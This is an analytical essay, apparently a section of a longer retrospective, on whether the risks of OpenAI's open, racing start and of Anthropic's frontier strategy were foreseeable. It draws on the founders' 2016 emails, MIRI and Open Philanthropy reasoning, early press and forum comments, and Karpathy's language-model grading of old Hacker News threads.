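| OpenAI (in 2023) and Google DeepMind (in 2024) adopted similar scaling policies | Voluntary policies postponed binding rules | Rivals copied a safety practice |
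| Anthropic reached the front of the field | It pushed everyone else to go faster | Rivals and governments had to listen to it |
| Amodei called for slower progress in 2026 | He admitted that safety work had fallen behind | He used the company's position to propose a remedy |
| Anthropic delayed a training run | The delay hardly slows AI | It gave up time in a close race |

Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from 2024 to 2026, has also made the critics' case. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the company first doubted whether it should work on capabilities at all, then stayed near the frontier without accelerating it, and later actively pushed it forward. During the same period, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI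 and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to learn from. He also thinks its distrust of its rivals and of China has made cooperation harder. If he is right, Anthropic increased both the number of teams and the enmity between them, in the terms of the 2013 model.

But Zarkesh also praised the company's research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, including a decision to move many researchers from capabilities to safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) likewise opposed the strategy, but accepted that commercial success helps a company influence policy and that Anthropic had probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Its main practical objection was that Anthropic planned to build a lead and use that time for safety research, but the lead would probably be less than a month.

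Others doubted Amodei's motives or his standing to lead a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company asking everyone to slow down was the one winning. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspected that a slower frontier would protect Anthropic's position. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, was unsure whether it could ever be right to build such a dangerous technology more safely than the competition, but argued that anyone who tries must do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

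Critics who expected Anthropic to become a strong competitor were right, as were those who expected it to weaken some of its commitments. Amodei agrees that being ahead accelerates the field, although nobody has measured by how much. The central charge, that Anthropic has made a catastrophe more likely, cannot be graded yet, because that would require a comparison with a world in which the founders stayed at OpenAI, took money from ordinary investors, or gave up building AI.

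### Evidence that would favour one reading

One useful test of the case for leading is whether rivals copied Anthropic only when it was ahead. OpenAI adopted a scaling policy like Anthropic's in December 2023, when Claude 2 was still weaker than GPT-4. If Anthropic's example influenced that decision, it suggests that a company can set standards from second place, which weakens the case for leading. But OpenAI may have been responding to the British government, which had already asked the leading companies to outline such policies ahead of a summit. Google DeepMind followed only in May 2024, after Claude 3 Opus had come out, so its policy doesn't show whether Anthropic needed to lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that Amodei accepts the Race to the Top can work from behind. Anthropic's defenders would need examples of practices that competitors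 ignored until it took the lead.

The response to Amodei's September essay may not show Anthropic's influence on its rivals. Trent reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours, but they may have been ready to agree with anyone who proposed a slowdown. The employees' statement had appeared in July, and all the companies had seen the same rapid progress and the same attack by OpenAI's agents. Evidence of influence would be stronger if rivals also delayed their own training runs or accepted a waiting period that put them at a disadvantage. Internal records could help as well. The critics would have support if an email showed an executive bringing forward a launch or cutting testing because of Claude. An email approving a safeguard because recruits kept choosing Anthropic would support Amodei.

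Anthropic's conduct will also be evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz criticised a leaked draft bill from the company because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Critics will have a stronger case if Anthropic then works to weaken a bill that contains the principles he proposed. Amodei's defenders will have a stronger case if the company supports such a bill even when that would mean losing its lead.

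The delayed training run offers an earlier test. Amodei said the delay was meant to help reach a higher standard of alignment and security. If Anthropic starts training in January because the six weeks are up, without showing that it has met that standard, the critics can fairly say that competition set the date. If it waits longer because the work isn't finished, and a rival overtakes it, that would be much better evidence that it puts safety first than anything it could do while comfortably ahead.

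## Did the decision-makers know the objections, and how did they answer?

Emails made public through a lawsuit between OpenAI's founders show that they read Alexander's essay within 16 days of its publication, because the head of a rival laboratory sent it to them.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Elon Musk that morning, under the subject line "congrats on the falcon 9", about the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had promoted open-source AI. He presumed Musk realised that openness was not "some sort of panacea" for safety. He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious points, mentioned other important considerations without listing them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

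Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) prints the exchange with its time stamps. Musk forwarded the message about six minutes after Hassabis sent it, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later that the essay was concerned with a hard takeoff. He wrote that if one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI.

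Sutskever did not dispute this reasoning. He replied that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

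The exchange took less than an hour. It contains no reply to Hassabis, so he may never have received the counter-arguments he asked for.

Sutskever summarized Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay fairly, since it relied heavily on a hard takeoff. But he did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, and he left out Alexander's closing worry about developers sacrificing everything else for speed.

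### How the exchange came out

OpenAI (2024) published the emails itself that March in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a reply to Musk's lawsuit. It wanted to show that Musk had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It removed Hassabis's name from the emails and, in the main text of the post, ended the quotation from Sutskever just before his remark about recruitment.

Hassabis's name became public in 2026, when Musk v. Altman went to trial. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the emails as Exhibit 516.

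Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure. According to OPB, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she had already told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The verdict therefore does not settle whether the founders took the warnings seriously enough.

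The exhibits are more useful than the verdict, but each side chose them to support its case. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence of a broken promise, and OpenAI wanted evidence that Musk had agreed to its plans. Neither side needed to prove how carefully anyone had thought about catastrophe, so people may have discussed it in records that aren't among the exhibits, or in conversations nobody recorded.

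### The founders' plans before the warning

OpenAI's founders had considered the danger of openness before Alexander wrote about it. In the interview that prompted his essay, Steven Levy asked whether they would be empowering a Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question and said it was something they had "debated quite a bit." Altman thought that many AIs would restrain a bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI that went wrong.

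Nobody in 2015 had evidence from advanced AI to test this. Altman relied on an analogy with human society, where criminals are rarely much stronger than everyone else combined. The analogy fails if one AI gets far ahead, or if attacking is much easier than defending. Greg Brockman acknowledged the first condition in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a *Wired* fact-checker. He wrote that many AIs "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check, but added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

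In private, the founders had planned more safeguards than Altman's interview suggested. In June 2015, Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In October, he suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a November email in which he planned to write into the bylaws that any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity" would need the board's consent before release.

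Yet three weeks later, Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The launch post was more careful, and it still included the word "safely" when MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it.

The founders had discussed the kind of process for withholding results that Alexander hoped they had, and they could have answered part of his objection by saying so. The emails show that the founders had independently foreseen the risk of publishing dangerous technology, but not whether they ever set up the Safety Board or adopted the bylaw.

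### Could OpenAI safely close later?

Sutskever's plan to share now and close later was reasonable if advanced AI was far away, because early publications would then do little harm. In February 2016, he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Informed people also disagreed about the danger. Hibbard called a hard takeoff unlikely that March, and in August Krakovna said that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness.

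But Musk seems to have thought that powerful AI might be close. In the same February exchange, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. If he meant the kind of AI Alexander feared, then by his own estimate, sharing everything into the medium term was a serious risk.

The plan also depended on OpenAI recognising when it was getting close. In a hard takeoff, a laboratory might have only weeks between a modest system and a dangerous one, and it couldn't take back what it had already published. Sutskever's plan therefore worked best if progress was gradual, although the objection he was answering was about a sudden jump.

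His other views in 2016 made this worse. He told Musk that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than powerful ideas. If ideas were the scarcest ingredient, a laboratory that published them was giving careless developers what they most needed. By July 2017 he had changed his mind and wrote that enough hardware would lead researchers to the right algorithms. This made publication look safer, since a competitor would also need the hardware, but he did not have that argument when he answered Hassabis.

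The evidence for the recruitment benefit was much better. In February 2016, OpenAI was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. According to Brockman, Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI could not easily outbid its competitors, so offering the freedom to publish made sense. Musk had said that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent.

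However, hiring good researchers mainly benefited OpenAI. Hiring them made the world safer only if they would have done more harm, or less good, at Google or Facebook. So the case for early openness depended on the case for having OpenAI at all.

### "Someone other than Google"

Altman had made that case to Musk on 25 May 2015, more than six months before the launch. He had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and promised to support regulation.

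The first step was plausible in 2015. Musk thought announcing $100 million for OpenAI would make it sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending on AI, so the founders announced $1 billion. Refusing to start a laboratory would not have stopped either company.

But it doesn't follow that another laboratory would help. Altman also needed to show that OpenAI would be safer than Google, and that Google would not become less careful in response. To support the first claim, the founders had OpenAI's nonprofit structure and their worries about Google's leaders. Musk has testified that he was inspired to start OpenAI by a conversation in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, shrugged off the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. That is Musk's own account, given in a lawsuit.

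OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google partly because they doubted its caution. Hassabis's email was evidence against that doubt, since he led Google's leading AI laboratory and worried that OpenAI was too reckless. But Hassabis did not control Google, and the founders also feared what a well-meaning person might do with too much power. Musk objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

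In their emails from 2015 and early 2016, the founders did not discuss the second point, whether Google would become less careful. They treated competition as a reason to move faster. On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make OpenAI's whole team "massive counteroffers" to kill the project, and suggested raising everyone's pay. The next day, OpenAI gave its founding team an extra $100,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency" and feared getting "whipped by Deepmind".

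If Altman had heard correctly, the counteroffers showed that DeepMind was already reacting to OpenAI. A bidding war for researchers isn't the same as cutting corners on safety, but it should have prompted the founders to ask what else DeepMind might do under pressure. They may have asked, but the question doesn't appear in these emails.

Musk recognised in a general way that the project could backfire. In April 2016, he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer. He described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

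### Hassabis's interest in the matter

Hassabis had reasons to discourage OpenAI whether or not he thought it was dangerous. OpenAI had recruited Sutskever from Google and was competing with DeepMind for staff. An influential open laboratory could also make a closed one look bad. In May 2016, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong.

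The founders were also unlikely to give Hassabis the benefit of the doubt. Brockman testified that Musk opened one dinner conversation by asking, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" (Digitpatrox, *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*).

But DeepMind could also use whatever OpenAI published, so a purely selfish rival might have encouraged OpenAI to keep publishing. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned that open research might be helping Google "for free".

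So it was reasonable for Musk to discount Hassabis's opinion, especially the "other important considerations" he didn't explain. Discounting Alexander's essay was harder to justify, because Alexander did not run a competing laboratory and readers could check his argument without trusting the person who had forwarded it. Sutskever handled this well by responding to the argument without commenting on the sender's motives.

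The founders could also have asked Hassabis what he would do if OpenAI became less open, or whether the two labs could agree on what neither should publish. A useful or evasive answer would have given them a better basis for judging whether he meant what he said.

### MIRI's answer, October 2016

By October 2016, MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit, had named the danger that the founders' emails don't mention. In a public Q&A that month, someone asked how OpenAI's existence had changed MIRI's strategy. MIRI answered that it saw OpenAI much as it saw DeepMind, as mainly an organisation for making AI more capable, but with an unusual interest in long-term safety.

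It named two drawbacks. More leading laboratories meant more chances for conflict and arms races, which it called a serious risk, and more money for advanced research would bring AGI closer. MIRI was therefore devoting more of its outreach to encouraging the big developers to collaborate, and slightly more of its research effort to work that would be useful if AGI came soon.

It also thought OpenAI could spread concern about AI risk to sceptical audiences better than MIRI could, and might become a mediator between laboratories because it was a nonprofit that wanted them to work together. MIRI welcomed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford.

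That paper was evidence for MIRI's hope, but writing a paper with a rival is easier than delaying a product for one. Musk's private emails about DeepMind would have made OpenAI look like a poor mediator, but MIRI could not see them. In December 2016, Musk worried that OpenAI was not on course to catch up with DeepMind, and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because its staff felt less urgency.

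MIRI also had mixed interests, since it competed with OpenAI for talented people, which might have encouraged criticism, but was on good terms with many of OpenAI's staff and hoped to work with them. Its 2016 answer was much milder than Yudkowsky's 2021 condemnation of OpenAI's launch. Either some people at MIRI were being diplomatic, or the case against OpenAI looked weaker before anyone had seen what OpenAI would become.

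### Open Philanthropy's reasoning, March 2017

Open Philanthropy made its grant five months after MIRI's answer. It certainly knew the objection to openness, because Alexander's essay was one of only three sources it listed on its grant page.

The grantmaker thought distributing AI broadly might reduce the risk but might also increase it, for example if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. It had noticed that OpenAI's more recent statements allowed for that possibility. On the evidence available in 2017, this was a good answer to Alexander. OpenAI had publicly said it expected to keep some technologies private, and Sutskever's email shows that its research director had privately held that view for more than a year.

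Open Philanthropy also wanted to work closely with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger grant and a partnership. Open Philanthropy hoped to strengthen safety work inside OpenAI, make such work more respectable elsewhere, and be in a position to shape policy if transformative AI seemed near.

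Open Philanthropy also planned to check whether this was working. It would hold informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, asking whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. It evidently did not assume that OpenAI was already doing good, because before renewing the grant it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI "move towards becoming" one.

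Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board gave it good reason to expect some influence. But one director can be outvoted, and Open Philanthropy did not explain what it would do if OpenAI ignored its advice. Its close personal ties to OpenAI's staff made communication easier but might have made it harder to judge them strictly.

The grant page does not mention a race or the possibility that OpenAI would bring dangerous AI closer, although MIRI had published both concerns five months earlier. Some people later blamed the grant for fuelling a race. Open Philanthropy did not answer either concern publicly, but it may have discussed them privately, since it wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking, and OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication. It had also consulted safety organisations, which it did not name.

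### Who foresaw the commercial pressure?

People close to OpenAI described this danger more precisely than most outside critics, but mainly after the grant. In January 2018, Karpathy wrote that a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract plenty of investment, but that its investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". That August, Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, read the draft terms for the for-profit arm. He called them "pretty plain vanilla" and thought it would be hard to pretend that investors would not care much about their returns.

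Altman tried to prevent this in his draft. He put duty to OpenAI's mission before any obligation to make a profit, and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's leaders therefore knew the risk when they created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and believed they had a safeguard.

It is less clear what anyone knew at the time of the grant. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said it had realised "in early 2017" that it would need billions of dollars a year. But the earliest emails it has published about a shortage of computing power date from June 2017, three months after the grant. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Open Philanthropy's whole grant was 0.3 percent of that. If the founders already expected such costs in March 2017, they should have told their new funder, because a nonprofit that needs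 billions of dollars will have to listen to whoever can provide the money.

Karnofsky apparently objected once he learned of the plan. In September 2017, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This account is third-hand, but it suggests that the partnership gave Open Philanthropy early notice of the change and a chance to resist it.

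### What prior knowledge proves

The January emails show that OpenAI's founders knew about the danger of publishing powerful AI. That doesn't prove starting out open was a mistake, since they could have known the risk and still been right to take it.

Whether openness was worth the risk depends on how much it raised the chance of a catastrophe and how much it helped to lower it. Suppose that a few years of publishing raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points but also attracted researchers to a careful laboratory. Openness would have been worth the risk if those researchers helped the laboratory lower the chance by 0.3 points, but not if they lowered it by only 0.05. These figures are invented, and the founders gave none for either effect in the exchange. Musk estimated DeepMind's chance of success but not the danger of helping someone careless.

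An hour of email on a Saturday morning is little consideration for a risk this large, but the founders had discussed safeguards since June 2015, so Sutskever's quick reply may have reflected months of thought. He also named a condition for changing the policy, and OpenAI became less open as its models improved. The founders seem to have accepted the risk of openness with a plan for limiting it, though the plan relied on noticing the danger in time.

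The record is worse for the founders on the objection about racing. Alexander's essay described a competition so intense that safety might lose out, and the founders had the essay. Their surviving answer is that Google should not win. That could justify competing only if they had reason to think Google would not take more risks with OpenAI close behind, and they give no such reason in their emails.

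## What else was said at the time, and what went unsaid?

Later writers quote Alexander and Hoffman because parts of their warnings resemble what happened. Hardly anyone now quotes the many other people who wrote about OpenAI in its first three weeks, but their reactions give a better idea of what an attentive reader might have concluded in December 2015.

### Articles and blog posts from the first weeks

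Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, had chaired the conference where OpenAI announced its launch. Three days after the launch, in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), he compared an algorithm to a recipe. A baker also needs eggs, flour and an oven, which in machine learning means data and huge computing facilities. Google and Facebook had already given away some of their algorithms, probably because they knew their real advantage was the data they held about everyone. Lawrence called OpenAI's plan to publish admirable but asked where it would get enough data. He thought building a system for sharing data might be much harder than building one for sharing algorithms.

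Lawrence was right about the importance of data. But OpenAI found much of its data on the public web, and computing power turned out to be the expensive part. Lawrence also assumed that OpenAI would keep sharing its methods.

James Allworth drew a gloomier conclusion from the same facts in Harvard Business Review's *Is Musk-Thiel's OpenAI Solving the Wrong Problem?* (2015). If OpenAI gave its research away, he argued, the companies best placed to exploit it would be those with the most computing power and private data, the same big corporations that worried OpenAI's founders. This happened at times, as when DeepMind used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run. But the most important transfer was from Google to OpenAI, which built its GPT models on Google's transformer.

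On their podcast Exponent, Ben Thompson and James Allworth also asked whether people were reading too much into a "strategy credit", Thompson's term for a choice that makes a company look good but requires little sacrifice. Sutskever's private email of January 2016, which defended sharing everything as a way to recruit, suggests their suspicion was at least partly right.

Others doubted that being a nonprofit would be enough. In MIT Technology Review (2015), Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of automation, asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity and said that things could still go wrong without a financial incentive. A week later, *Artificial Intelligence and Nonprofits* (Siegel, 2015) passed on a comment from the Digital Civil Society Lab, which saw "no reason to assume that the nonprofit structure is sufficient" for OpenAI's goals. Critics now say nearly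 the same thing about OpenAI's board and its investors, but the comment was only a few sentences long and didn't explain how the structure would fail.

Much of the coverage was friendly or relaxed. Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, an interview with the new team, wrote that OpenAI's freedom from financial pressure let it claim "sky-high moral grounds". Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, wrote in Fortune that he was not frightened of intelligent machines, because his study of history suggested that humans eventually harness their technology. But he passed on a colleague's complaint that OpenAI had plenty of famous backers from the technology industry but no policymakers or consumer advocates.

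In *OpenAI*, Ben Goertzel, who later supported the petition for transparent AI, called the new laboratory "a Very Good Thing" and agreed with its founders that open source was the best practical route to safety. He expected OpenAI to begin with deep learning but to switch if another approach did better. He thought it might then put money and staff into outside projects such as OpenCog, the open-source AI project he had co-founded.

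The blog post *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* says its writer had not been worried about a killer AI until OpenAI promised to give the technology to everyone. The blogger thought the world would be fairly safe if Mark Zuckerberg or Larry Page controlled the first superintelligence. The blogger also suspected that Musk and Altman had a simpler motive than safety, which was that they wanted a share of whatever came next because neither had a major stake in Google or Facebook.

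| Who | What they expected or doubted | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence in The Guardian | Algorithms are of limited use without data and computing power | Right, though OpenAI found data on the web and stopped sharing its best algorithms |
| Allworth in Harvard Business Review | Big companies will exploit what OpenAI shares | Partly right, but OpenAI gained more from Google's research and became a big company itself |
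| Digital Civil Society Lab | A nonprofit structure may not be enough | A close match: OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 |
| Lin | Things can go wrong without a profit motive | Hard to grade, because the profit motive returned |
| Lashinsky | Humans eventually harness technology | No AI takeover so far, but he gave no date |
| Goertzel | OpenAI will stay open and may adopt other methods | Wrong: it stayed with deep learning and closed its best models |
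| The December blogger | Openness is dangerous, OpenAI will probably be irrelevant, and its founders want a stake | OpenAI closed its best models and became a leader; its later value doesn't prove what the founders wanted in 2015 |

Several of these writers said OpenAI lacked something they already cared about. Lawrence had founded an initiative for open data. Goertzel wanted support for OpenCog. The December blogger openly used the blog to find AI companies to invest in, and accused Musk and Altman of doing much the same. Because the critics raised so many separate concerns, at least one was likely to match later events.

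Yet Lawrence, Lashinsky, Goertzel and the December blogger did not ask whether OpenAI would make its rivals hurry. People who had read Bostrom and his colleagues knew about the danger of a race, but it evidently did not occur to everyone who thought about the launch.

### What ordinary readers said

Comment threads contain even more of the opinions that later writers leave out. When Slashdot, a technology news site, linked to Allworth's article under the heading *Is OpenAI Solving the Wrong Problem?*, its readers left 167 comments. One reader wrote that giving products away is how people gain power in a capitalist system, and that OpenAI's backers would later have "no trouble converting power into more money". A later writer could quote this comment as a prediction of OpenAI's commercial turn. In 2023, Slashdot linked to a Vice report under the heading *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised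 Not To Be*.

Other readers of the same article expected the opposite. One thought AI research did not need so much money that the founders would have to depend on investors. Another wrote that the founders already had the money and so did not have to make a profit. OpenAI later decided that it needed billions of dollars a year. Many comments had little to do with OpenAI. Some readers debated whether fearing AI was like fearing very clever children, and two argued at length about whether a rattlesnake produces venom without human labour.

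The reader's prediction about power and money was right, but it rested on a general suspicion of rich people who give things away. Anyone who expects every charity to become a business will sometimes be right, and the reader did not mention the cost of computing or the terms investors would demand.

OpenAI's launch drew a bigger response on Hacker News, a forum run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then led. The announcement thread had 376 comments. A LessWrong user who read the thread in 2015 complained that people did not seem to think they needed expertise in AI safety to have strong opinions about it.

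### Grading a month of old comments

Ten years later, Andrej Karpathy, who had been on OpenAI's first research team, had a language model grade that thread and hundreds of others. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, explained that he had been reading the forum's front page from December 2015 and judging the commenters' foresight himself when he realised a model might do it better. He collected the 30 front-page articles from each day that month and sent each one, with its comments, to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58.

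Karpathy's prompt told the model to use "our benefit of hindsight". The model had to summarise each discussion, research what had happened since, and pick the "Most prescient" and "Most wrong" comments. It also had to grade individual commenters, with example grades from A+ to F, and score each discussion from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect. *Hall of Fame* ranks the commenters by average grade (Karpathy, 2025). The top commenter averaged 3.83, or A−, over 25 grades. Six of the top 16 had only three or four grades each, so luck could easily have put them there.

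Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025) scored the OpenAI thread 10 out of 10 for interest. That score depends on hindsight, but the forum's users also found the launch unusually interesting in 2015, giving the announcement 1,107 points, more than three times as many as any other article on that day's front page.

Karpathy's method has a big advantage over collecting famous warnings because he chose the discussions by date. Users had voted the articles onto the front page before anyone knew how things would turn out, and he asked the model for the worst predictions as well as the best. Someone searching today for people who foresaw OpenAI's troubles would miss most of the bad predictions. But the selection was not completely blind, because the model had information about the outcome when it chose which commenters to grade.

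Some of the grades were sensible. One commenter had predicted that Oculus, a virtual-reality company, would do better in the long run than Pebble, which made smartwatches. Pebble shut down about a year later, and Facebook's parent company built its virtual-reality business on Oculus.

Many other grades had little to do with prediction. One person got an A for an accurate account of American bombing in the Second World War, and another got a B+ for recommending *Still Alice*, a story about Alzheimer's disease. When the project was discussed on Hacker News, one user pointed to a C− given to a commenter for writing that Apple's programming language Swift "could become a serious Javascript competitor". In context, this was more of a hope than a forecast. Karpathy agreed that the model was too willing to grade comments that made no strong prediction. He had also noticed that it recognised many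 usernames and seemed slightly biased as a result.

__rito__ started a discussion by posting Karpathy's article. On the second page of the discussion, a user complained that the model had judged claims about dates still in the future. Another user pointed out that Karpathy had called the results "very interesting" without evaluating them. Karpathy had also used an OpenAI model to grade people's opinions of OpenAI, which is a reason to check those grades by hand.

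Even a perfect grader of this kind would measure accuracy, not foreseeability. For example, one parent predicts rain before every school fair, while another reads a forecast that gives a 2 percent chance of rain and says rain is very unlikely. If it rains, the first parent gets an A and the second gets a worse grade, even though the second parent's judgement was better.

Some Hacker News users suggested giving more credit for correct predictions that looked unlikely at the time, such as one that a single person made and 50 others disputed. This would stop people from earning top marks by predicting the obvious. But, as in the patent test, an outcome that only one person in 51 expected was probably hard to foresee. The change would make it easier to find perceptive commenters, but a high grade for one of them would make it harder to blame everyone else for missing the outcome.

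To test foreseeability, a grader would have to judge each commenter's reasons using only what people could have known in December 2015. A language model trained only on text from before then might be able to do this, but Karpathy asked ChatGPT 5.1 to look up what happened afterward.

### Soares changes the record

Anyone who counts old comments also assumes that people wrote what they thought. There is reason to doubt that Nate Soares, who led MIRI when OpenAI launched, did so.

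In MIRI's post on launch day, Soares wrote that he had been talking to Altman and Brockman and looked forward to their teams working together. He was "excited to see OpenAI joining the space" and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research". In November 2021, he struck out that sentence and added a note. As he remembered it, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015, but had expressed only the optimism. He also worried that readers might think he had welcomed OpenAI's work on capabilities, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. He explained that he had meant OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation, but he hoped it would also do a good amount of alignment research.

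This could be an honest correction. MIRI's public answers from October 2016 show that it had similar concerns within ten months of OpenAI's launch, long before GPT-3 or the Microsoft deal. Soares also had to admit that he had published something misleading, which would be an odd thing to do just to claim foresight.

But hindsight may have affected his memory. By November 2021, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Soares's colleague Yudkowsky had condemned OpenAI's launch. Fischhoff's students misremembered their own predictions about Nixon's trips after six months at most, and Soares was trying to recall a mixture of feelings after six years. He seems to have known this was difficult, because he added "IIRC" ("if I recall correctly").

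Both explanations may be true. Soares could have been worried in 2015 and later remembered being more worried than he was. An email from December 2015 listing his concerns would show that they were real, but not exactly how much "a bunch of pessimism" was. Either way, a survey of opinions published that month would count him as a supporter, which he says would give the wrong impression.

### How common were private doubts?

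In 2017, Hoffman reported that nobody he knew would defend OpenAI's founding idea as their own opinion. This is the earliest account of private doubts. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, thanked him for saying what "a lot of people were thinking privately", but added that this was an assumption.

Later recollections are less consistent. In a 2024 forum discussion about Altman, one person thought that people would already have agreed in 2015 with the lessons they were now drawing from OpenAI's history. Another strongly suspected the same, but asked how much weight people had given those points at the time, and admitted they hadn't been there. People can easily agree that the powerful can be untrustworthy and still support a particular laboratory.

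Someone active in AI-risk circles when OpenAI began recalled that people took the idea of founding such a laboratory seriously, although "the most careful thinkers were against it". This may be true, but it is hard to judge ten years later who the most careful thinkers were without being influenced by who turned out right. If OpenAI had become a model of restraint, people might now remember its supporters as the careful ones.

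The same person recalled that it had been "kind of crazy" in 2015 to expect any profit from AI. Perhaps few people in AI-risk circles did expect it, but the old posts contradict this as a general description. The December blogger thought that Musk and Altman were hoping for a share of the next company worth tens of billions of dollars, and Lawrence wrote that Google and Facebook were already making money from ad-targeting algorithms.

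Another recollection, from 2023, is that an AI race was the one thing "everyone" had been trying to avoid in the early 2010s. "Everyone" can only mean a small group here, and the recollection doesn't fit Altman's proposal in May 2015 for a Manhattan Project to build AI before Google did.

### Why people kept quiet

Some people attribute the lack of open criticism to deference. A commenter on Hoffman's post thought that Musk was "too high-status" for people to feel comfortable telling him that OpenAI was a mistake. The December blogger did criticise OpenAI, but then reasoned that Musk and Altman were probably much smarter about AI, so "surely" they had thought of the same objections. Hacker News users may also have hesitated to attack the head of the company that ran the forum. If people held back for these reasons, a count of published objections would understate how many people had them.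 Some people may also have trusted the founders to have answers, but the founders' surviving emails contain none on the question of racing.

People who knew OpenAI's staff had another reason to be careful. Soares hoped to work with Altman and Brockman, and Hoffman had once shared a house with Christiano. Public criticism could have damaged such relationships or made it harder for allies inside the laboratory to be heard. Soares does not say this is why he left out his pessimism, but it would be understandable. If people often held back for this reason, the published record understates doubts most among those who knew OpenAI best. The founders could also have heard doubts privately, so the lack of published criticism does not prove that nobody warned them.

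Some people may have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. A commenter on Hoffman's post reported that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". Another commenter, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, disagreed and said colleagues there had discussed the danger seriously over lunch. They thought it would matter eventually, but that existing systems were nowhere near dangerous. Where the first description was accurate, that attitude would have discouraged researchers from objecting publicly, and so lowered the count of objections.

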